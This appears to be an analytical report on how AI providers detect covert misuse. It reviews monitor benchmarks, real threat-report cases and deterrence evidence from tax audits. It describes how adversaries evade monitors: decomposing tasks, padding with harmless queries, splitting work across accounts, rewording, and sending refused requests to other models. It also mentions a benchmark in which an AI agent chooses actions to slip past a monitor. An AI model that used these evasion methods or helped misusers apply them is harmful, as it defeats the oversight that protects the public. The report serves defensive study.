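The estimate will probably be too high. Buser compared the fakes with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the fakes tended to do well in the covert tests, but the overall detection rate was lower in the covert tests, at 79.5%. An earlier study found that a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Results also vary greatly between places. IFSEC Global reported that American undercover officers got mock weapons through checkpoints more than 70% of the time, down from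 95% two years before.

A provider could show some reviewers a fake query alone and others the same query with its conversation, to measure how many misses are due to a lack of context. It could also include fakes that the AI assistant has wrongly marked as harmless, to measure how often reviewers overrule it.

The closest equivalent of a covert test would be to invent a whole campaign and send it through ordinary accounts over several weeks without telling the reviewers. If reviewers recognise 80% of the fakes in their queue but the provider misses most of the invented campaigns, the fault is probably in the software that decides what reviewers see.

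## How well automated monitors find hidden campaigns

Reviewers can recognise a harmful query only if a monitor flags it for them. If people read everything the monitor flags, the review rate *r* for a harmful query equals the monitor's catch rate, the share of harmful queries that it flags. Greenblatt's example assumed a 5% catch rate for a monitor that flags 0.1% of traffic. Both numbers matter, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every harmful query but save reviewers no work. Researchers have since measured catch rates for tasks split into innocent-looking pieces, though usually at false-positive rates far higher than human reviewers could handle.

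### One query or a whole history

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse to answer. They had a weaker model split each question into parts that looked harmless, then tested whether a monitor could tell these parts from the parts of questions on related subjects that guarded models do answer.

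The monitors were measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful query a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single queries, little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering the whole question. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This training gave the defender an advantage, since a real provider would not have a sample of the adversary's own queries to train on.

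They also tested monitors that judge a user instead of a single query. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries, kept each user's 30 most suspicious queries as ranked by the trained classifier, and had a model judge the user from those. The trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at identifying what several queries had in common.

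AUC averages over all thresholds, but a provider can use only strict ones. The table shows the catch rates these AUC values would imply if the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless cases followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Catch rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (single queries, off the shelf) | 18% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.76 (single queries, trained) | 39% | 9% | 1.8% |
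| 0.86 (users, larger model) | 60% | 21% | 6% |

The last row gives catch rates per user, which do not build up over a campaign as the rates in the other rows can. The monitor has already judged the user's history, and judging nearly the same 30 queries again the next day will usually give the same result.

### What padding does to a monitor's memory

The monitor with the simplest kind of memory read only a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100 of them. It worked well when half of those queries were harmful, but failed when the adversary added enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out of view.

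Keeping the 30 most suspicious queries works better, because an ordinary question about recipes doesn't displace a suspicious one about viruses. But padding still lowered precision, the share of flags that are correct, for every classifier Brown and colleagues tried. One reason is that a long history contains many harmless queries that look suspicious. Suppose 4 of a user's 400 queries are harmful, and 10% of the harmless ones score as high as a typical harmful one. Then about 40 harmless queries and the 4 harmful ones are candidates for the 30 places.

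Giving the monitor the whole history does not solve this. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read every message from every session in order. Both monitors' catch rates fell by about half when the researcher rewrote the attacks so that the evidence existed only across sessions. The full log fitted easily into the model's memory, but the model failed to pick out the evidence. A monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments performed well on both the original and the rewritten attacks. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and monitors from a single model family, but its results are consistent with those for the 30-query buffer.

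Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a memory that padding with harmless sessions cannot dilute. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. Software ticks off a component when the AI supplies it to a user, and flags the user once the ticks cover a set share of any one list. Harmless sessions and repeated components add no ticks. A monitor that compressed the user's history lost accuracy under both padding and repetition.

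This design tracks what the AI gave the user, which is harder to disguise than the user's stated reason for asking. But the lists cover only attacks the experts thought of. The ticks also never expire, so a security engineer who uses the service for years could complete a list through ordinary work. Isak and Dressman assume the adversary keeps to one account and does not adapt to the monitor.

### Catch rates for whole conversations

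The highest catch rates come from Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 synthetic conversations in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a web browser. Some test whether monitors notice malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The conversations relevant here start from 582 harmful goals, each split into 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven. Another 583 conversations contain harmless multi-step tasks for comparison.

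The monitors were language models that gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table shows results for Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, at thresholds where it wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor read | AUC | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message only | 0.90 | 78% |
| The conversation so far, judging the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% |
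| The conversation so far, judging the assistant's latest action | 0.95 | 94% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model had picked out | 0.95 | 93% |

Context helped, as it did for Brown and colleagues, but even the monitor that read one message at a time did well. The pieces in this benchmark often look more suspicious than the parts of a biology question. In one conversation, the agent collects employees' passwords and logs in with them, which looks bad even without context.

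Small monitors caught nearly as many hidden campaigns as large ones. Among models from one family that read the whole conversation, one with 2 billion parameters caught 88% and one with 27 billion caught 97%. A provider could afford to run the smaller one on a lot of traffic.

The difficulty is the 10% false-positive rate, which would give a service with 10 million conversations a month a million false flags. When Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold with Gemma 4. Too many harmless conversations received the highest possible score, so no stricter setting could separate them from the harmful ones. A provider would need finer scores, or a better monitor to check the flags before people review them.

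Padding the harmful requests with harmless ones lowered catch rates by only 1 to 5 percentage points. But the padding was light. The researchers inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half, which gave about three harmless requests for every seven harmful ones. The results don't show how often monitors would catch an adversary who sent 99 harmless requests for every harmful one.

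The benchmark also scores timing, and the monitors did badly on this measure. It gives credit only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, which the four monitors in the table managed in 17% to 50% of harmful conversations. Nearly all the other flags were early, and late flags, which would come after the harm, made up at most 3%. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message the agent had not yet sent. An early flag is useful to a provider trying to stop a campaign, as long as the reviewer can see what the preparation is for.

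### From a catch rate to a detection probability

The 78% catch rate can be used to estimate the chance of detecting a longer campaign. If a monitor reads one message at a time, has the same independent chance of flagging each request, and catches 78% of seven-request conversations, it flags each request about 20% of the time, since the chance of missing all seven is then 0.8^7, or 0.21. By the same reasoning, a monitor that wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations of that length flags about 1.5% of harmless requests.

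That is more than Greenblatt thought people could afford to read. If the provider raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, and the scores again follow bell curves, the catch rate falls from 20% to about 3.8%. This is close to the 5% that Greenblatt assumed. If reviewers read every flag and recognise half of the harmful queries among them, the detection probabilities are:

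| Harmless requests flagged | *P*, 10 harmful queries | *P*, 100 harmful queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 85% |

The conversion assumes that reviewers check each flag before the campaign ends, that the service's harmless traffic resembles the benchmark's, and that the bell curves hold at very strict thresholds, where nobody tested them. It also assumes independence, which is again the most doubtful assumption. If the monitor missed 22% of the harmful conversations because it could not recognise that kind of request, rather than by chance, *P* cannot exceed 78%. The catch rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

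The conversion also assumes an adversary who makes no effort to fool the monitor. Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword 40 conversations that a monitor had caught, and at most 5 then escaped, but the model could change only the text around the agent's actions, not the actions themselves. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, in which the AI agent is the adversary and chooses actions that fit its cover story. At a false-positive rate of 1%, half of that benchmark's 40 attacks always escaped a strong monitor. A human adversary who can choose both words and requests probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

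### Campaigns spread across accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation or one user's history misses whatever the adversary does elsewhere. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 addresses this by grouping requests with similar content, regardless of who sent them. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

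The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that one AI model had divided among several others, each working in a separate account. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
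| 10 | Single-conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.5% |

Grouping caught about a fifth more campaigns in the harder test. On a large service, harmful conversations might be one in a million instead of one in a hundred, so a group of similar requests would contain many more innocent ones.

Six testers who could see the monitor's inner workings spent two months attacking it. They found that changing the vocabulary of related requests could make the monitor sort them into different groups, and the researchers altered the design to make this harder. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to jailbreak the model, because they reused versions of the same trick across accounts. This is encouraging for the provider, since an adversary who finds a disguise that works has good reason to keep using it.

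### When harmless users want the same answers

Sun and colleagues, whose theorem set a limit on even an ideal monitor, also tested eight practical defences, which did much worse than the ideal. One was a version of Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor. The test used the 91 harmful programming tasks from the earlier example and 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same pieces of work. It allowed each defence to wrongly block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

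No defence met both caps and reliably stopped attacks. In the main test, the best defence within the caps kept a running summary of earlier requests, and 97.6% of attacks still succeeded. Three others let through about 94% of attacks but blocked too many harmless requests. The remaining four, including the cross-account monitor, stopped no attacks. On task families that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every defence that stayed within the caps. The running summary cut this to 2.5%, but only by blocking 65% of the harmless requests for the same pieces.

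Five of the eight monitors distinguished requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic very well, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99, so misunderstanding the requests does not explain the monitors' failure. When they had to distinguish the adversary's requests from harmless requests for the same piece, the AUCs dropped to around 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The running summary blocked about 0.65% of the adversary's requests and 0.64% of harmless requests for the same pieces. Over 100 requests, the adversary would have a 48% chance of at least one block, and a harmless programmer would have a 47% chance. A reviewer who received a flag would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the sender was an adversary, despite the 48% chance of catching one.

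Results for *TwinGate* (2026), a defence for services that cannot tell users apart, depend heavily on the comparison. It links requests that seem to serve the same purpose. In its own tests it clearly beat three other defences, one of which wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic. Sun and colleagues, who include two of TwinGate's creators, found that it blocked nothing at settings that met all their caps. At settings that met only the cap on harmless requests for the same pieces, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

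The tasks in this study are synthetic, and the researchers chose them in a way that favours the adversary. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 could be completed from separately requested pieces, and the researchers kept the 91 of these for which they could produce at least ten harmless versions of every request. Like the theorem, the results therefore apply only to projects in which every piece has harmless lookalikes. The study is also designed so that monitors cannot link the adversary's requests to each other. A comparison defence with access to labels showing which requests came from the adversary stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

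### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether monitors work, but they gave the monitors different information and different harmless traffic.

| Test | What the monitor could use | Harmless comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One complete conversation | Ordinary tasks with several steps | 78–96% caught, 10% false positives |
| Brown and colleagues, user histories | The 30 worst of up to 400 queries from one user | Parts of questions on related subjects | AUC of 0.79–0.86 |
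| Brown and colleagues, many accounts | Similar requests from all accounts | Ordinary coding and web tasks | 66% caught, 1.5% false positives |
| Sun and colleagues | All requests, with no link between the adversary's accounts | Requests for exactly the same pieces | About 2% stopped within the caps |

Monitors did best when they could see the whole campaign and harmless users were doing something else. The contrast between the last two rows is the most informative, because both tests split the work across accounts and Sun and colleagues included a version of the same monitor. The main difference was the harmless traffic. Grouping similar requests finds the adversary, but it also picks out ordinary users if they often ask for things that resemble the pieces of a project.

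For a given danger, a provider could tell which case applies by counting how many of its users ask for each piece. None of these studies did that with real traffic. Until somebody does, a catch rate from a benchmark with ordinary tasks is best treated as an upper estimate for adversaries who hide among specialists.

In one of Sun and colleagues' set-ups, which favoured the defender, a monitor stopped every attack when the adversary had one attempt at each piece, but nearly 99% of attacks succeeded when the adversary could retry once after a block. Their results for repeated attempts are less relevant to human review, because when a flag silently sends a query to a reviewer, the adversary gets no such feedback until the ban.

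## What providers have reported about real campaigns

The fullest public account of real campaigns is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. It describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, weapons projects and five cases in biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are better evidence of what adversaries can do than of how often they do it.

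### Five cases in biology

In the biology cases, working scientists reached Claude, Anthropic's model, by getting around the controls that block users in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and research like theirs can lead to vaccines and drugs as well as weapons.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the project, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. One flag led to many users, as it should when linkage is good, but only because someone followed it up. The platform also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention. An adversary usually cannot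 choose those terms, but here an intermediary already had them.

A second researcher, who worked on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

If a campaign sent 2,000 messages and one in ten was harmful, reviewers who read 1% of traffic and recognised half of the harmful messages they read would have a 63% chance of detecting it, so it would not be surprising if such a campaign lasted for weeks. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the account or how many messages it had answered by then, so nobody outside the company can infer a review rate from the case.

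In the third case, what looked like one customer's account belonged to a reseller and was shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, in about an hour, so a review the next morning would have come too late to stop it. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus.

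A shared account also dilutes each customer's queries with padding that the other customers supply and pay for. If the grant application took 100 of 20,000 messages, it accounted for one message in 200, the share at which an adversary did best against the running-total test.

In the last two cases, which involved toxins, the classifiers also let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, not to evaluate new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons.

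The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose and erred on the side of caution. Its investigators had whole projects to examine, and a reviewer with five minutes and one query will not do better. The recognition probability *s* assumes that a query is either harmful or not, but in these cases the people with the most evidence could not tell which.

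Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases because the scientists had broken its rules on location, so it did not have to decide based on the science. An adversary living in a supported country would not break those rules, and the provider would have to act on its reading of the science alone.

### How long a ban lasts

After the first investigation, Anthropic banned all the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

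OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after the company had acted against it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found state-linked groups trying out software that opens paid accounts automatically, and pooling accounts from several AI companies. Google says this insulates the groups from bans, and that they cover part of the cost by abusing free trials.

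These cases support the low end of the earlier estimates, in which five bans delayed a campaign by ten days rather than fifteen weeks. But the operators who returned so quickly ran a service or an organisation, and had people whose job was to restore access.

### How adversaries have split their work

Splitting a harmful project into smaller requests doesn't always require many accounts. An Iranian hacker in Anthropic's report used free accounts registered to 16 separate one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work across later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets also divided its project among sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Both cases are real examples of the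 weakness that the benchmarks measured, though Anthropic doesn't report what share of the divided requests it caught.

In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was designing a swarm of armed drones. The team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance programming. It had opened the accounts months before the drone work began, perhaps for innocent reasons, so a provider that distrusts new accounts would have had little reason to distrust them.

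The largest networks belong to companies that wanted to copy Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others from covertly distilling Claude. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported a rise in similar attempts on its own models that month, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

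The September report gives enough detail to work out how hard some of the networks used each account.

| Lab | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |

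Moonshot's accounts made about 56 requests each over the ten days, or fewer than six a day. O'Gara's average subscriber makes ten queries a day, so by volume alone these accounts would have looked like light users. A rate limit could catch the accounts in the last two rows but not those in the first. Alibaba also had a spare pool of accounts, and its traffic quickly moved there when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000.

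At the $20 per account assumed earlier, Moonshot's network would have cost about $108,000, or 36 cents a request. An AI company can easily afford that, and stolen payment cards may have made it cheaper. A lone adversary who needs 1,000 answers and also stops at 56 per account would need only 18 accounts, at a cost of $360. The cost of splitting a campaign across accounts is therefore little deterrent, even to one person.

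But an individual may lack the other resources these labs had. An operation like theirs has to obtain thousands of identities and payment methods, keep the accounts separate and replace them when they fail. The labs mostly paid proxy services to do this, and those services exist because many customers in the same position want access. A person working alone without such contacts would first have to learn how to do it, and could be cheated or noticed with each purchase.

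Renting access from a reseller avoids most of that work, as the customer with the grant application showed, but it exposes the queries to the reseller. Anthropic found that some proxy services save their customers' exchanges and sell them, so an adversary who hides from the provider's reviewers may be leaving a copy of the whole campaign with a criminal. A lone adversary could also lose access because of something another customer did. Anthropic traced the shared account's logins to infrastructure used by a group of accounts it had already banned, and it now tries to attribute whole networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

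Anthropic's success against the distillation networks is weak evidence about its chances of finding 18 accounts. Distillation needs an enormous number of answers, which leaves patterns that a campaign of 1,000 queries does not. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to look for distillation.

### When refused requests go to another model

In the first biology case, the operator set up the platform to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, instead of trying to persuade Claude to answer every request. The operator tested this arrangement before putting it into use. The scientists may hardly have noticed the refusals.

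Zhipu made a similar choice. Its researchers tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model, but the safeguards spoiled the results. They gave up and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is the closest thing to deterrence in Anthropic's report. The safeguards lowered the gain from a campaign (*G*) by making the answers less useful. They did not raise the chance of being caught or the penalty for being caught, and fear of detection seems to have played no part in the decision.

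Moving to a weaker model can still prevent some harm. If the bird-flu researcher had been malicious, a model that could do little more than clerical work would not have helped much. Sending the request to a competitor's equally capable model prevents nothing unless the competitor also reviews it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that adversaries may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of the campaign. Suppose an adversary divides 100 harmful queries equally among four companies, each with a 5% chance of catching any query it receives. Each company then has a 72% chance of catching at least one of its 25 queries. The chance that at least one company detects the campaign is 99.4%, the same as if a single company had received all 100 queries, and that company can warn the other three. Without a warning, the adversary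 loses one service and carries on with the others, and the chance that all four detect the campaign on their own is only 27%.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share findings with other companies. After the first biology investigation, Anthropic informed the authorities and the AI labs whose models the platform had used. Such sharing raises the linkage probability across companies, just as matching payment records raises it within one.

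Companies cannot share warnings about a model that runs on the adversary's own computer. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help write a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work but did not affect the system already in use.

Yet some adversaries keep using a monitored service when a free, unmonitored alternative exists, so reviewers still have misuse to find. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy. They could have run a Chinese open-weight model without being monitored, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they did not. ChatGPT may have written better English, or the staff may have been used to it.

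### Verified access for biology

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that classifiers alone cannot separate good uses from bad in highly technical subjects, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI has already built such a programme around GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Eligible organisations worldwide could apply from September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories in October.

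Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology. Ordinary users can therefore ask more about harmless biology. Restricting only the small dangerous part of a subject also leaves reviewers with fewer innocent flags.

Verified access includes identity checks, which make it easier to link activity to the same person. A small programme also has little traffic, so the same reviewers can read a larger share of it. But anyone who gets in meets fewer refusals. Suppose ten adversaries apply, vetting turns away eight, and reviewers catch one of the other two. The last one gets expert help that they couldn't have got through an ordinary account.

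Anthropic's cases also show how hard the vetting would be. Several of the scientists had real laboratories and credible institutions, so an identity check alone would have passed them. The provider would have to judge the institution and the project as well. Even an honest applicant may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

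### Why the caught cases are not a fair sample

Threat reports describe only the campaigns that a company caught, investigated and chose to disclose. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month. That count is consistent with a total of about 50 networks if OpenAI caught 80% of them, or about 400 if it caught 10%. A rise in the count could mean more misuse or better detection.

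The campaigns that companies catch probably differ from those they miss. Suppose 100 careless adversaries and 100 careful ones each run a campaign, and the provider catches 90 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones. Someone who read only the provider's files would conclude that adversaries are mostly careless, although half were careful. Relatedly, Anthropic says that openly stated malice often shows that an actor is not very sophisticated.

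Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or the even more capable Mythos models. This is one of the report's more reassuring facts, but it has the same problem. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept adversaries away, or some adversaries may have used the models skillfully enough to go unnoticed.

The reports offer almost no direct evidence about deterrence, because people who considered starting a campaign and decided against it leave no record. The number of reported cases would fall if publicity about bans deterred half of would-be adversaries, but it would also fall if those people moved to another company's model or found a better disguise.

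The providers' reports do not give review rates or the number of queries that reviewers searched to find each case. Anthropic comes closest to giving a total in its account of a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. If five of the 35 were worrying, investigators would have looked at six harmless projects for each worrying one, compared with 2,000 harmless flags in the earlier example. Knowing who is asking can evidently narrow a search much more than the wording of a query does. But this works only for people with a traceable institution, and it puts many innocent scientists under suspicion because of where they work.

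Some summaries make the report sound more conclusive than it is. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described Anthropic as having voluntarily blocked five concerning chats. This overstates what the classifiers did, because in three of the cases they let much of the work through and Anthropic banned the users later. Gounder also pointed out that there are no legal guardrails against such misuse, which helps explain why the public record depends on what companies choose to disclose.

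### Estimating the campaigns that nobody found

A provider could estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing detection channels that work separately. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways it learns of misuse. Other companies can also be a channel, as WhatsApp was when its lead began an investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

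Suppose a provider's monitors find 40 campaigns in a year, outside tips reveal 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The monitors found 12 of the 30 campaigns that the tips revealed, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all campaigns, there were 100. In general, with *a* and *b* campaigns on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

N ≈ ab/m

The two lists contain 58 different campaigns, so the provider missed about 42.

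Bans can distort the estimate, because a campaign that the monitors have stopped may never produce a tip. Suppose early bans leave eight of the 12 shared campaigns on only one list, four on each. The lists then contain 36 and 26 campaigns, with four in common, and the estimate rises to 234. To avoid this, the provider could keep running each channel on the stored records of accounts that another channel has already caught.

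Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low. If another 100 campaigns use a disguise that fools the monitors and also gives outsiders nothing to report, the lists do not change and the estimate is still 100, half the true number. For the rarest dangers, there may be too few cases to compare. If three campaigns are on one list, two are on the other and none are on both, the formula requires dividing by zero, so it sets no upper limit on the number of campaigns.

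Test campaigns can show what review misses because the provider knows they exist. A red team (people hired to play the adversary) could covertly run a series of the invented campaigns suggested earlier, each built around a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project.

If the provider caught 12 of 20 such test campaigns, its detection probability would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. If it also caught 30 real campaigns that year, the likely total would be 50, with a range of 38 to 77. Even catching all 20 tests would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%. The provider would have to run about 300 tests and catch every one to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of campaigns, which is hardly practical if each test takes months.

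The estimated number of campaigns also depends on how well the red team imitates real adversaries. If real campaigns are half as likely to be caught as the tests, 30 detections imply 100 campaigns instead of 50. The provider should therefore use several teams with different skills and report the results separately for each kind of disguise.

Such tests would also help a provider interpret a year in which it caught nobody. If it had a 60% chance of catching each campaign, it would miss all of four campaigns only 2.6% of the time, so it could be fairly confident that fewer than four had taken place. If the chance were 10%, it would miss all of 28 campaigns about 5% of the time.

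## What sampled inspection has achieved in other fields

AI providers' own cases provide almost no evidence about deterrence, but a tax authority can measure it directly by threatening a random group of taxpayers with an audit, leaving a similar group alone and comparing what the two groups declare.

### Threatening to check every return

In January 1995 Minnesota's revenue commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them that the department would closely examine their next state and federal returns and might reopen earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the year-to-year change in what they declared with the change among about 3,400 people who received no letter. The table shows how much more letter recipients with incomes of up to $100,000 declared and paid.

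| Taxpayers | Extra income declared | Extra state tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,131 | $87 |
| With business or farm income and quarterly tax payments | $2,004 | $186 |
| Others | $670 | $36 |

The first row is an increase of about 6%. If a quarter of these people had been underpaying, the top of the range suggested by surveys, the letter recovered about $350 from each of them. The sample deliberately overrepresented business owners and people on low incomes. When the results are adjusted to match the population, the gain in tax falls to $41 and is no longer statistically significant. A more precise measure, the balance people owed when they filed, still shows a clear effect.

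Taxpayers earning more than $100,000 reacted differently. Some declared more and some less, and a test unaffected by extreme incomes showed a modest overall fall in the income they declared. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod analysed the same experiment in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* and found that people with more opportunity to evade responded much more strongly, as the table suggests. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), they proposed that wealthy taxpayers reacted this way because an audit is a negotiation, and someone who expects an auditor to challenge part of the return has a reason to start with a low figure.

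The wealthy group most resembles a patient adversary, since its members could afford advice and had time to prepare. It had only 582 people, including those who got no letter, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't establish it. An adversary who learned that people would read their queries might similarly put more work into a cover story instead of giving up.

Minnesota also tried persuasion by letter. Telling 20,000 people that most taxpayers are honest raised payments modestly, but telling another 20,000 what their taxes pay for did not. Coleman notes that some recipients may have taken either letter as a hint that an audit was coming.

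The experiment differs from query review in two important ways. The commissioner threatened to examine every return in the group, whereas a provider reads a small share of queries. A user can also take on a new identity by opening a new account, which a taxpayer cannot do.

### Income that somebody else has already reported

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger experiment in Denmark that tested both past audits and threats of future ones in a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest alone. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some recipients that they would be audited and others that the chance was one in two.

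The auditors found that people had hidden well under 1% of the income that an employer or bank had already reported to the government, but roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income reported by employers and banks, because they were already declaring almost all of it.

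The condition for deterrence, P > G/(G + L), helps explain the contrast. Suppose someone could hide $1,000 of tax, and would have to pay it plus a $400 penalty if caught. Then *G* is $1,000 and *L* is $400, so only a detection probability above 71% would deter them. Random audits never have a detection probability anywhere near that high, but a computer that compares every return with the employer's figures can easily exceed it. Such checks cover most Danish income, so total evasion is low even though the tax authority audits few people.

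For an AI provider, this is a reason to prefer independent records, such as payment details and suppliers' reports, over reading more conversations. But no third party can report what a user intends to do with an answer, so a provider would rarely have evidence as conclusive as the wage statements employers send to tax authorities.

The quality of an audit also affects what people do afterwards. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied how much of the undeclared income an audit uncovered. People complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one. In several other experiments, people cheated more straight after an audit, apparently because they misjudged the chance of another.

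Most query review avoids this problem because users never learn that their queries were reviewed. The problem arises when a provider asks a suspected user for an explanation or identification and then clears an adversary, who learns that their story works. Kasper and Alm also found that relatively honest taxpayers reacted most strongly to audits. If AI users respond the same way, visible checks will have the largest effect on relatively honest users, who need them least.

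### How certain punishment has to seem

A provider that wants to deter people can try to make detection more likely or its consequences worse. Research on crime has found much better evidence that the first works, although Becker's model treats the two as close substitutes. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of that research, reports that changes in police presence consistently deterred crime, whether a city hired more officers or used them differently. Lengthening already long prison sentences had a modest effect at most.

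One possible reason is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose that someone minds each further year in prison 10% less than the year before. Doubling a sentence from 20 years to 40 then makes it only 12% worse to them, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected punishment. People who are arrested can also feel shame and lose their jobs, whatever the sentence. A ban on an account in a false name has neither effect, so the certainty of punishment will lose some of its deterrent effect online.

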